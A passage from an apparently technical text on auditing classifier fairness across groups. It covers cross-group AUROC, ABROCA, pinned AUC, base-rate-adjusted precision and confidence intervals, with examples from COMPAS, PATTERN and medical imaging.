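| COMPAS: did not reoffend | Black | 0.737 | 0.604 |
| | White | 0.701 | 0.813 |
| Census: income above $50,000 | Black | 0.923 | 0.865 |
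| | White | 0.898 | 0.944 |
| Framingham: heart disease within ten years | Men | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| | Women | 0.768 | 0.737 |
| German credit: repaid the loan | Under 25 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| | 25 and over | 0.788 | 0.802 |

The COMPAS model was slightly more accurate for Black defendants by the within-group figures. But it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who did in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% of pairs when the races were reversed. The standard errors of both cross-group figures are about 0.02, so the gap is far too large to be noise. A different algorithm that optimises the ranking directly gave almost the same result (0.599 and 0.827), which suggests that the choice of model did not cause the gap.

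Comparing members of one group with people from both groups shows which group the model misranks more often. The model ranked white reoffenders above non-reoffenders of both races in 64% of pairs, and Black reoffenders in 77%. The gap was smaller for non-reoffenders, whom the model correctly ranked below reoffenders of both races in 78% of pairs if they were white and 70% if they were Black. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the disparity consists largely of the model underestimating the risk of white reoffenders. It scored fifteen of them as lower risk than nearly every Black defendant who did not reoffend.

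### What differing base rates do to xAUC

The NeurIPS reviewers of Kallus and Zhou's paper disagreed about how to interpret an xAUC disparity. One objected that even the best possible predictor can have a large disparity and that a badly calibrated score can have none.

In the running example, both cross-group AUROCs are 0.96 with the raw score, so the disparity is zero. But no single mapping from that score to probabilities is calibrated for both groups. Calibrating each group separately moves people in A up the ranking relative to people in B, so A's positives outscore B's negatives 99% of the time and B's positives outscore A's negatives 85% of the time. This increases the disparity to 0.14, but it also improves the overall ranking, raising the pooled AUROC from 0.961 to 0.973.

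The difference in recorded base rates alone could explain the whole gap in cross-group AUROC that Kallus and Zhou measured for COMPAS, though the arrest records may themselves be biased. If the scores are calibrated by group, their log-odds follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the AUROC is 0.72 in each group, then ProPublica's base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants imply cross-group AUROCs of about 0.57 and 0.84. That gap is wider than the measured one, and using base rates for violent offences alone (21% and 12%) would widen it further.

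In each of the other three datasets, too, the group with the lower cross-group AUROC is the one in which the positive outcome is rarer.

Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that treating the disparity as unfair assumes that a random innocent person from either group should face the same risk of a ranking error, whatever the base rates. The conference's summary of the paper's reviews called this a potential weakness but not a fatal one, because the paper offered xAUC as a diagnostic and did not claim that it was better than other measures. That seems fair. An auditor who finds an xAUC disparity should check calibration by group next. If the scores are not calibrated, the developer may be able to correct an offset between groups. If they are calibrated, closing the xAUC gap will usually make the probabilities wrong for at least one group.

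Closing the gap between cross-group AUROCs is technically easy, because a developer can move a whole group up or down relative to others without changing its within-group AUROC. Kallus and Zhou transformed one group's COMPAS scores until the two cross-group AUROCs were 0.724 and 0.716, and the pooled AUROC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. They presented this as an illustration and doubted that risk scores should be adjusted this way.

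Some later researchers have aimed for equality. *FairPOT* (2025) counts a score as fair if the xAUC disparity is below a chosen tolerance. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) sets up training to keep every within-group and cross-group AUROC close to the overall AUROC. The reviewer's objection applies to both goals whenever base rates really differ.

### One figure for each group

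With k groups there are k² within-group and cross-group AUROCs, so an audit of ten groups would have 100. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a shorter summary. They distinguish how well a model ranks people against others in their group (within-group discrimination) from how well it ranks them against the whole population (group-level discrimination). Their group-level AUROC covers every positive-negative pair in which at least one person belongs to the group.

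Some researchers argue that clinics apply the same treatment thresholds to everyone, so a patient's risk counts as high or low relative to the whole population. They tested the idea on PREVENT, an equation that estimates ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data from 166,088 patients, 1.8% of whom developed the disease during follow-up. They also computed a group-level version of the concordance index, which is related to the AUROC and measures how often the patient in a pair who fell ill earlier had the higher score.

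| Group | Within-group AUROC | Group-level AUROC | Within-group concordance | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

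Within-group figures are nearly equal across ethnic and racial groups, but group-level figures differ much more. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that group-level measures reveal disparities that the usual measures miss. But PREVENT ranks Hispanic and Asian patients worse than others by group-level AUROC and better by group-level concordance. Wang and colleagues describe the two patterns as related but not identical, and they don't explain the reversal. The table is good evidence that cross-group rankings vary, but without an explanation for the reversal, it is poor evidence about which group fares worse.

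A group-level AUROC can also be higher for the group that the score serves worse, because it mixes two kinds of error. For the score in the first table of this section, the group-level AUROC is 0.86 for B and 0.76 for A, even though B's positives score above A's negatives only 13% of the time. B's AUROC is high because most pairs involving B consist of one of A's 2,000 positives and one of B's negatives, and the score ranks those pairs correctly.

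Kallus and Zhou avoid this problem by comparing each group's positives with everybody's negatives. This gives 0.79 for A's positives and 0.39 for B's, which makes the harm to B's positives clear. An auditor can also compare each group's negatives with everybody's positives, which gives two figures per group and separates missed positives from false alarms.

### Curves that cross

Two groups can have the same AUROC but different ROC curves. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers whose ROC curves have different shapes but the same AUROC of 0.80. These can be treated as one classifier's curves on two groups, C and D.

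| FPR | Recall in C | Recall in D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The classifier finds a larger share of group C's positives than of group D's at FPRs below about 0.28, and a larger share of D's above that. The areas between the two ROC curves on either side of this point are exactly equal, so both groups have the same AUC.

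Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed a measure in which such differences cannot cancel. They call it ABROCA, for absolute between-ROC area:

ABROCA = ∫ |recall in C at FPR f − recall in D at FPR f| df, for f from 0 to 1

ABROCA is the area between the two groups' ROC curves, or the average gap in recall at equal FPR, whichever group's recall is higher. For C and D it is about 0.09. ABROCA equals the difference between the two AUROCs when the curves don't cross, and is larger when they do. Gardner and colleagues give its practical range as 0.5 to 1, which looks like a mistake, since the area between two curves above the diagonal can't be more than 0.5.

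One study measured the area between the ROC curves for male and female students (ABROCA), using five models that predict who will drop out of an online course. The data covered 44 courses, with more than a million students in the test set. In one business course, the worst model's two curves crossed four times and its ABROCA was 0.043, compared with 0.013 for the best two models.

Averaged over all the courses, a decision tree had the highest AUROC (0.715) and the second-lowest ABROCA (0.028). Gardner and colleagues reasonably concluded that accuracy and fairness need not conflict. But the model with the lowest ABROCA (0.018) had an AUROC of 0.558, and a model that predicts poorly for everyone can easily have a low ABROCA. Auditors should therefore report each group's AUROC alongside ABROCA.

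Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, recommend interpreting ABROCA with care, partly because chance alone inflates it in small samples. They still consider it useful for finding differences between groups that have equal AUROCs.

Averaging over the whole chart can understate a gap in the range where the classifier will operate. Between C and D, the average gap in recall at FPRs below 0.1 is 0.27, three times the overall ABROCA. Gardner and colleagues note that one can limit the calculation to the relevant range. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* applies a similar idea to training, constraining the ROC curves so that decisions are fair over a chosen range of thresholds.

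Like the within-group AUROC, ABROCA does not measure differences in error rates at a common threshold. It compares recall at equal FPR, and two groups usually reach the same FPR at different thresholds. ABROCA is 0 under the raw score, the calibrated score and the poor score that ranks A above B, because groups A and B have identical ROC curves under each. Yet under the poor score, a common threshold flags 63% of A's negatives and 5% of B's.

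### Pinned AUC

Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, encountered cross-group errors in their work on toxic comments. Their early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". In 2018 they proposed pinned AUC to detect such errors. An auditor computes it by taking the AUROC on a dataset in which half the comments mention the group and half are a random sample of all comments.

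*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains why pinned AUC can mislead. Like any pooled AUROC, pinned AUC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for four kinds of pair, and the weights depend on how many toxic and harmless comments each half of the pooled data contains. If the share of toxic comments is the same in every group, each kind of pair has a weight of 25%. Otherwise the weights shift, and pinned AUC changes even if the model's scores do not.

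Pinned AUC is computed on a group's comments pooled with an equally large random sample of the full test set, so it can change with the share of toxic comments in the group even when the classifier stays the same. On a test set of 77,000 artificial comments, half of them toxic, an early version of Jigsaw's classifier had a pinned AUC of 0.87 for "gay". Deleting a random half of the harmless comments containing the word left 1,136 comments, about two-thirds of them toxic. Pinned AUC rose to 0.91, which made the classifier look less biased. The bias shows up mainly in pairs of a harmless comment containing "gay" and a toxic comment from the random sample, when the harmless one scores higher. The deletion reduced the share of these pairs among all the toxic-harmless pairs compared from 25% to about 17%.

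The remedy is to leave the pairs unmixed. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), the same team replaced pinned AUC with three separate figures for each group:

- the AUROC within the group;
- the AUROC of everyone else's positives against the group's negatives, which is low if the group attracts false alarms;
- the AUROC of the group's positives against everyone else's negatives, which is low if the classifier tends to miss the group's positives.

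With only two groups, the last two are the xAUCs that Kallus and Zhou proposed the same year. Unlike pinned AUC, none of the three changes with a group's base rate if the group's score distributions stay fixed.

The team added a check for offsets too small to put any negative above a positive. For positives, it equals one half minus the probability that a random positive from outside the group outscores a random positive from inside it. The calculation for negatives is the same. A result of 0 means neither side tends to score higher. In the example with the poor score, A's positives outscore B's 92% of the time, so the figure for B's positives is −0.42. All of the team's measures can still look perfect if a group's scores are more spread out but have the same average, and no negatives outscore positives.

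### AUROC as evidence for high-stakes tools

Government agencies have relied on within-group AUROCs to argue that their tools are unbiased. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) reviews the use of AUROC to justify risk tools in US criminal justice, child welfare and education. Its main example is PATTERN, which the Department of Justice uses to sort people in federal prisons into four risk levels. The level affects which programmes they can join and whether they can earn credits towards early release.

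In 2020 the department called PATTERN neutral because its AUROCs were nearly equal for different racial groups. That conclusion doesn't follow, as the earlier example of two groups with equal AUROCs of 0.60 shows. The department has also moved PATTERN's cut-offs several times, partly to reduce racial disparities. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-offs, so it can't show whether those changes worked.

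Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues are less convincing when they translate AUROC into an error rate. They estimate an average error of 7.5% for PATTERN's violent reoffending score, which had an AUROC of about 0.77 in data where 15% of people were rearrested for violence. Their formula assumes that all misclassifications are equally likely, which doesn't suit a finely graded score. If the scores of positives and negatives followed bell curves of equal width, the error would be at least about 14% at any threshold, hardly better than the 15% from flagging nobody. This more realistic estimate strengthens their point that a score with a respectable AUROC can still lead to poor decisions.

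Ryan Baker, one of the three people who proposed ABROCA, led a reply with Bosch and colleagues, *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024). They argue that any measure used alone has most of the same faults, and they criticise Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues for using accuracy as the standard of comparison, since accuracy is a worse guide when positives are rare. They recommend AUROC as one of several measures, along with separate tests for bias.

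Baker and colleagues are right that dropping AUROC would not fix these problems. But within-group AUROC is weak in an audit because it leaves out every comparison between groups, so it cannot detect when one group's scores are too high. Each group's recall and FPR at the tool's actual cut-offs can reveal this, and the Department of Justice's more recent reports on PATTERN include some measures at specific thresholds. The Department also concedes in these reports that AUROC gives little information about how accurate the high-risk label is, but it still compares AUROCs by race to judge neutrality.

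## Comparing precision between groups with different base rates

AUROC within each group doesn't measure what share of that group's flags are correct, so an auditor may use precision, which does. But precision depends so heavily on the base rate that a good classifier can have low precision when the base rate is low, and a poor one can have high precision when the base rate is high.

Suppose the running example also has a group C (unrelated to the C of the crossing ROC curves). It has 10,000 people and a base rate of 20%, like A, and its positives have the same score distribution as A's. Its negatives score 0.36 higher on average than A's, so more of them pass the threshold of 1.64.

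| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Average precision | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The classifier separates positives from negatives equally well in A and B, but it flags twice as large a share of the negatives in C. Precision and average precision make B look like the group the classifier fails, because C's higher base rate keeps its precision above B's. With 20% positives and a recall of 0.80, C's precision would drop to B's level only if the classifier flagged 60% of C's negatives, which is not much better than flagging people at random.

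### Gaps that base rates could explain

This matters in published audits. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) tested a model that detects four conditions on chest X-rays. They defined bias as a difference in performance between groups and measured it by the gap in AUPRC. Averaged over the four conditions, the gap was 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age (under and over 70) and 8.7 for race (the largest gap among White, Black and Asian patients). They concluded that the model's performance was unequal, especially by race.

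In Mottez and colleagues' data, the four conditions were about equally common in men and women but not across the other groups. All were more common in older patients. An enlarged heart appeared in 18.3% of the images of Black patients and 11.5% of those of White patients, while fluid around the lungs appeared in 33.3% and 40.0%, respectively. They warned that such differences could confound the results but still compared the raw AUPRCs.

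As a rough calculation, suppose the model had an AUROC of 0.80 for every group and condition, with normally distributed scores as in the running example. (Mottez and colleagues kept only conditions with an AUROC above 0.70, so 0.80 is plausible.) The base rates alone would then produce average AUPRC gaps of about 1 point for sex and 6 to 7 points for both age and race. Most of the gap by race could therefore come from base rates. The gap by age is smaller than base rates alone would produce, so the model may rank older patients less accurately than younger ones, which the AUPRCs would hide.

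Mottez and colleagues justified their definition by arguing that there is no evidence that X-rays from some groups are harder to classify. That is a reason to expect similar ROC curves, but not similar AUPRCs. In their only comparison of error rates, for fluid around the lungs in women, the differences between races were small before any correction, at most 0.023 in recall and 0.015 in FPR.

The F1 score has the same weakness, because it combines recall with precision. In the running example it is 0.80 in A and 0.38 in B. *BenchX* (2026), a benchmark of models that detect cancer in scans, found much lower F1 scores for patients aged 40 and under than for older ones on one dataset. Tumours were not equally common in all its groups, so the lower F1 scores alone don't show that the models are worse at detecting tumours in young patients. The benchmark therefore also reports a "balanced" AUROC,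 which gives positives and negatives equal weight. This balancing doesn't change the AUROC, which is already calculated from rates within each class.

Other papers avoid precision. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the gap in AUROC between groups as its main fairness measure, partly because diseases may be more common in some groups than others. This keeps auditors from mistaking a difference in base rates for a fault in the classifier, but AUROC doesn't show how often a positive prediction is wrong.

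### Why the AUPRCs of two groups are not on one scale

Random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.25 is therefore barely better than guessing in group A, where the base rate is 0.20, but more than ten times better in group B, where the base rate is 0.02.

The worst possible score differs too. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that no classifier, however bad, can reach some parts of a precision-recall chart. Say a classifier finds 80% of A's positives and makes as many mistakes as it can. It can't flag more than the 8,000 negatives that exist, so its precision is at least 1,600/9,600, or 0.17. In B the same reasoning gives 160/9,960, or 0.016. In general:

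precision ≥ b·recall / (1 − b + b·recall)

The region below this curve is unachievable. On the ROC chart there is no such region, because any combination of recall and FPR is possible. Integrating the curve over recall from 0 to 1 gives the smallest possible AUPRC:

minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − b)·ln(1 − b) / b

The minimum possible area under the precision-recall curve rises with the base rate. It is 0.010 for group B (base rate 2%), 0.107 for group A (base rate 20%), and 0.31 at a base rate of 50%. A classifier gets this minimum when it ranks every negative above every positive.

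Boyd and colleagues give an example from a film database. In one task, predicting a person's gender, about half the cases were positive, so the AUPRC could only lie between 0.31 and 1. In another, predicting the genres a person had worked in, about 5% were positive, so the AUPRC could lie between 0.02 and 1. An AUPRC of 0.4 is worse than guessing in the first task and fairly good in the second, but averaging over tasks counts the two scores as equal.

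In the running example, the unachievable region accounts for only a small part of the gap in average precision between groups A and B. Their minimum achievable average precisions differ by about 0.10, while their actual average precisions differ by 0.31.

### Trying to take the base rate out

A and B have identical ROC curves, so a correction that works should give them the same value and give C a lower one.

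| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Minus the base rate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Divided by the base rate | 4.4 | 29 | 4.1 |
| Rescaled so that random = 0 and perfect = 1 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Boyd and colleagues' normalised area | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Area under the precision-recall-gain curve | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.961 |
| Average precision at a common base rate of 20% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

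Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting, dividing and rescaling in their simulations, and none removed the effect of the base rate. In the table above, subtracting still leaves B last, and dividing puts B far ahead of A.

These corrections fail because the effect of the base rate depends on the classifier. When the base rate falls from 20% to 2%, average precision stays the same for a perfect ranking but drops by 0.18 for a random one, 0.31 for the ranking in A, and 0.39 for the ranking in C. An adjustment based only on the base rate can't be right for all four rankings. It would also need the shape of the ROC curve, and an auditor who has that curve doesn't need to correct average precision.

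The normalised area that Boyd and colleagues propose subtracts the minimum AUPRC and divides by the distance between the minimum and 1:

normalised AUPRC = (AUPRC − minimum) / (1 − minimum)

The worst ranking then scores 0 and the best scores 1 at any base rate. However, the values in between still depend on the base rate, and a random ranking still gets 0.10 in A and 0.01 in B. In one experiment, Boyd and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Its normalised area was 0.785 on a test set balanced in the same way and 0.316 on the original test set, which had 24 negatives per positive. They call the difference disconcerting and recommend the normalised area only as an improvement on the raw one. It is a reasonable way to average results over test sets whose base rates differ a little, but not to compare A with B.

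### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, changed the axes of the chart instead of the area. They started from a classifier that flags everybody, whose recall is 1 and whose precision is the base rate. Any operating point with a precision or recall below the base rate has a lower F1 than this, so they treated only values between b and 1 as useful. They then stretched that range to run from 0 to 1, using reciprocals because F1 is an average of reciprocals:

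precision gain = (precision − b) / ((1 − b)·precision)

recall gain = (recall − b) / ((1 − b)·recall)

The precision-recall-gain chart has several of the ROC chart's advantages. A classifier that flags everybody is always at the same point, whatever the base rate, and straight lines correctly interpolate between operating points. Flach and Kull object to the ordinary AUPRC because it takes an arithmetic mean of precision values, which they consider meaningless, and they show that it can favour models with lower expected F1.

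But the area under the new curve still depends on the base rate. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, rewrote the two gains in terms of recall and FPR:

precision gain = 1 − FPR/recall

recall gain = 1 − (b / (1 − b)) · (1 − recall)/recall

The formula for precision gain does not contain the base rate, but the formula for recall gain does. At the threshold of 1.64, precision gain is 0.94 in both groups, while recall gain is 0.94 in A and 0.995 in B. Precision gain, on the vertical axis, can therefore be compared fairly between groups at equal recall, but the horizontal axis stretches recall differently in each group. The left half of that axis covers recall from 0.20 to 0.33 in A and from 0.02 to 0.04 in B. As a result, the area for B depends mostly on its few highest-scoring positives.

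Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* that when positives are very rare, nearly all the gains are close to 1, so the area hardly distinguishes good classifiers from mediocre ones. In the running example, if the classifier worked much worse in B, with an AUROC of 0.90 instead of 0.96, B's area would fall only from 0.998 to 0.989. That is still higher than A's 0.981, so an auditor would conclude that the classifier served B better.

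Sutariya and Petersen found, while building their audit toolbox, that the area under the precision-recall-gain curve may not exist in small groups. The area starts at a recall gain of 0, where recall equals the base rate, so the curve needs a point at or to the left of that recall. Precision is undefined until the classifier flags somebody. If the person with the highest score is a positive, the first point on the curve has a recall of one divided by the number of positives, or more if several positives tie. A group of 400 people with a base rate of 2% has 8 positives, so its curve would then start at a recall of at least 0.125, well above the base rate of 0.02.

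Without ties, the area is undefined whenever the group has fewer than 1/b² people, where b is the base rate, and the top-scoring person is a positive. The limit is 25 people at a base rate of 20%, but 2,500 at 2%. A better classifier is more likely to put a positive first, so it is more likely to leave the area undefined.

Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox therefore offers a partial area that starts at a higher recall gain chosen by the auditor. This removes the undefined values, but the groups are still compared over different ranges of recall, because a given recall gain corresponds to a different recall in each group.

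### Precision at one common base rate

The last row of the table does what the others attempt. Instead of correcting the area afterwards, it recomputes precision at every threshold as if each group had the same base rate. The arithmetic is that of correcting an enriched test set, except that the target is a shared reference rate and not the group's real one. Siblini and colleagues put it into a single formula, where b is the group's base rate and b₀ the reference:

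precision at b₀ = TP / (TP + w·FP), with w = b·(1 − b₀) / (b₀·(1 − b))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false flags. In group B, with a reference rate of 20%, w is 0.082, so the 490 false flags count as 40 and precision is 160/200, or 0.80, the same as in A. C's precision stays at 0.67 because its base rate is already 20%. The adjustment moves B from far behind C to clearly ahead, which is the right order for comparing how well the classifier separates positives from negatives.

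Siblini and colleagues tested the formula on credit card data with 0.17% fraud. It gave almost the same AUPRC as 1,000 repetitions of the older method, which discards random negatives until the test set reaches the reference rate. They also simulated a classifier on a million cases, lowering the base rate from 50% to 0.1%. The ordinary AUPRC fell sharply, but the AUPRC at a reference rate of 50% barely changed.

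They suggest using the measure to compare subpopulations such as children, adults and elderly people, with the groups' average base rate as the reference. In the running example, the average base rate of A and B is 11%. At that rate, A and B both have a precision of 0.66, and C has a precision of 0.50.

The choice of reference rate affects the size of a gap. C's average precision is 0.07 below A's at a reference rate of 20% and 0.15 below it at 2%. When ROC curves cross, the choice can also change which group scores higher, just as the leading team in RARE25 changed with the share of positives in the test set. Siblini and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ranked 30 models on each of several hundred public datasets. On the four datasets with under 1% positives, measures recomputed at a reference rate of 50% ranked the models more as AUROC did than as the original measures did. At that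 rate each false positive counts for much less, as it does in AUROC. They therefore advise a reference rate close to the real base rate. When groups differ as much as A and B do, no single rate is close to both, so it would be sensible to show the comparison at each group's rate.

The method assumes that a group's positives and negatives would keep their score distributions if the base rate changed, and it requires the groups to be at comparable operating points. With the calibrated score and a cut-off of 0.5, B's recall is 0.375 and its FPR is 0.0025, so its precision at a reference base rate of 20% is 0.97, against 0.84 for A. B looks better only because the cut-off is in effect much stricter for B. Comparing the groups at equal recall, or over the whole curve, avoids this mistake.

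The method also can't add information that the test set lacks. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that precision estimates from a limited test set often have large errors when positives are rare.

### The choice made by Petersen and colleagues

For risk scores in general, Petersen and colleagues required a measure of class separation that ignores calibration, doesn't drift with the size of the test set and is largely independent of the base rate. Ordinary AUPRC depends too much on the base rate. They chose AUROC as their main measure and the area under the precision-recall-gain curve for cases where positives are rare, and they plotted the curves alongside both measures.

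AUROC meets all three requirements. The second choice, the precision-recall-gain area, is weaker because its values cluster near 1 when positives are rare and can then be undefined in small groups. The case studies by Petersen and colleagues would not have revealed this. In the first, on young offenders in Catalonia, 34% reoffended, and every group analysed had at least 100 people in the test set. In the second, on depression, they sampled equal numbers of people with and without the diagnosis, so they left out the precision-recall-gain area. Petersen later co-wrote the toolbox paper that reported the undefined values. When positives are rare, precision at a common base rate or the partial AUROC seems a better complement to AUROC.

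Petersen and colleagues say they are not recommending specific measures for every application. Their distinction between scores and decisions matters here because precision at a common base rate describes the score, while B's low precision describes the decisions.

### Is the gap that disappears an artefact?

Some researchers would say that nothing is lost when the precision gap between A and B disappears. Corbett-Davies and Goel extend their argument about differing risk distributions to precision. On this view, an auditor who reports the gap between 0.84 in A and 0.75 in B, at a single cut-off on the calibrated score, wrongly attributes a difference between the populations to the classifier.

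This defence doesn't apply to the much larger gap between 0.80 and 0.25, which comes from applying one threshold to the raw score. That threshold flags people in B at a much lower level of risk than people in A, which is unequal treatment under Corbett-Davies and Goel's own standard.

In the Broward County COMPAS data, fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with that score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Using a cut-off of 7 for both sexes would therefore mean detaining some women who are less likely to reoffend than some of the men who go free. Women's lower precision at that cut-off would be a useful warning of this problem, but recomputing precision at a common base rate could hide the difference.

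Others regard low precision as a harm in itself, whatever its cause. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) summarises the case for equal precision as people "who are awarded similarly should be similarly deserving". *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that equal precision means the same share of each group's flags are wrong. Three out of four flags in group B are wrong, and a needless search or biopsy harms the people wrongly flagged even if the cause is their group's low base rate.

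Both positions have a point. B's negatives as a whole are no worse off than A's, but anyone who treats a flag as strong evidence will wrong a larger share of the people flagged in B than in A. How much this matters depends on what a flag leads to. A precision of 0.25 may be acceptable for finding 80% of the sick if a flag leads to a free check-up, but a precision that low probably isn't acceptable if a flag leads to an arrest.

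An auditor can keep the questions apart by reporting a separate figure for each.

| Audit question | Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score separate positives from negatives equally well? | Average precision at a common base rate of 20% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| How many of the people flagged are flagged wrongly? | One minus precision at the group's own base rate | 20% | 75% | 33% |
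| Does the threshold demand the same evidence from everyone? | Chance of being positive for a person exactly at the threshold | 40% | 5% | 29% |

In C the developer needs better data or a better model, because the score works less well there. In B the score is fine, and the options are a stricter threshold or a second test before anyone acts on a flag. For example, a second test that confirms 90% of the flagged positives and 10% of the flagged negatives would leave 144 correct flags and 49 false ones. Precision in B would rise from 0.25 to 0.75, while recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.72.

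### What happens if equal precision becomes a rule

Requiring equal precision is a cruder fix, because raising B's precision to A's 0.80 with a stricter threshold would leave two-thirds of B's positives unflagged.

Requiring equal precision can also have odd effects within a group. In *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) looked for the most accurate classifier with equal precision in every group. If performance is similar across groups, that classifier uses a separate threshold for each group. If performance differs widely, the best classifier may not use thresholds, so it could flag some people but not members of the same group who have higher scores.

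Groups may also become equal because results get worse for all of them. In one simulation in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), a training method that pushed two groups towards the same proportion of wrong flags raised that proportion in both.

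## Telling a real group difference from chance

The figures for groups A and B so far describe 10,000 people each. An auditor usually has a smaller sample, and recall varies from sample to sample. Even if a classifier treats two groups identically, a test set will show some gap between them, so the auditor has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

Published audits often don't check whether a group difference could be due to chance. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, describe an audit of models that detect how students regulate their own learning. The auditors concluded that one model worked "somewhat" better for Hispanic and Latino students than for white students, based on AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80, though only 18 of the 72 students were Hispanic or Latino.

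### The rarest class in the smallest group

Recall comes only from positives, so its margin of error depends on how many positives the test set has, not on how many people. For a recall of r measured on n positives, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

A random sample of 1,000 people from group B has about 20 positives, so a recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 18 points. The FPR comes from the other 980 people, and its margin is only 1.4 points. With 200 positives, the margin on recall would shrink to about 6 points, but getting that many would take a random sample of about 10,000 people from B.

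Although the AUROC uses both classes, adding negatives barely reduces its margin of error when positives are rare. In the sample of 1,000, which has 20 positives, the margin is about 0.037, and it would stay about the same with ten times as many negatives. The number of positives in the smallest group therefore limits the whole audit when positives are rare.

In tiny groups, a classification measure can also take only a few values. With four positives, recall can only be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) show in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that such counting effects bias classification measures, which matters most when an auditor compares groups of very different sizes.

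### An interval for each measure

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples. The margin formula above gives the textbook version, the Wald interval. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found that the Wald interval captures the true value far less reliably than people assume, and that the textbook rules for when it is safe are misleading. The interval clearly fails when a classifier finds 20 positives out of 20, because the formula gives a margin of zero.

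"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" recommends the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for small samples. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed share. For 20 out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 1. It suits recall, FPR and precision, since each is a share of some set of people.

The standard confidence interval for AUROC uses DeLong's method. It calculates the share of negatives that each positive outscores and the share of positives that outscore each negative, then estimates the uncertainty from how much these shares vary. If the sample is perfectly separated, the shares don't vary and the interval has no width. The audit toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen therefore switches to Newcombe's method when a group has 50 people or fewer or when separation is perfect. Newcombe's method calculates the uncertainty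 separately for each candidate AUROC. A limit on the number of positives would be safer than one on group size, because the toolbox still uses DeLong's method for the sample of 1,000 people from B, where nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 positives.

AUPRC is harder to estimate reliably because precision at low recall depends on a handful of top-scoring people. In *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, Boyd, Eng and Page (2013) compared eight estimators on simulated data with a known true area. Average precision, a conservative version of the trapezoid rule, and interpolation through the median precision at each recall all performed well. An estimator that assumed normally distributed scores remained biased at any sample size when the scores followed another distribution. An estimator based on the convex hull of the ROC curve still overestimated the area with 10,000 cases.

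Most auditors would get an interval for average precision from the bootstrap. They draw many new samples from the test set, with replacement, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Drawing positives and negatives separately keeps the base rate fixed. But with few positives, the bootstrap intervals in these simulations contained the true area less than 95% of the time. A resample of 20 positives includes only about 13 different ones, so it behaves like an even smaller test set. Boyd, Eng and Page recommend simple formulas instead, including one on the log-odds scale, where n is again the number of positives and AP is average precision:

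log-odds of AP ± 1.96 / √(n · AP · (1 − AP))

The table applies these methods to random samples of 1,000 people from each group, assuming that each sample matches its population exactly.

| Measure and method | A (200 positives) | B (20 positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (Wilson) | 0.80 (0.74 to 0.85) | 0.80 (0.58 to 0.92) |
| FPR (Wilson) | 0.05 (0.04 to 0.07) | 0.05 (0.04 to 0.07) |
| Precision (Wilson) | 0.80 (0.74 to 0.85) | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.36) |
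| AUROC (DeLong) | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.97) | 0.96 (0.92 to 1.00) |
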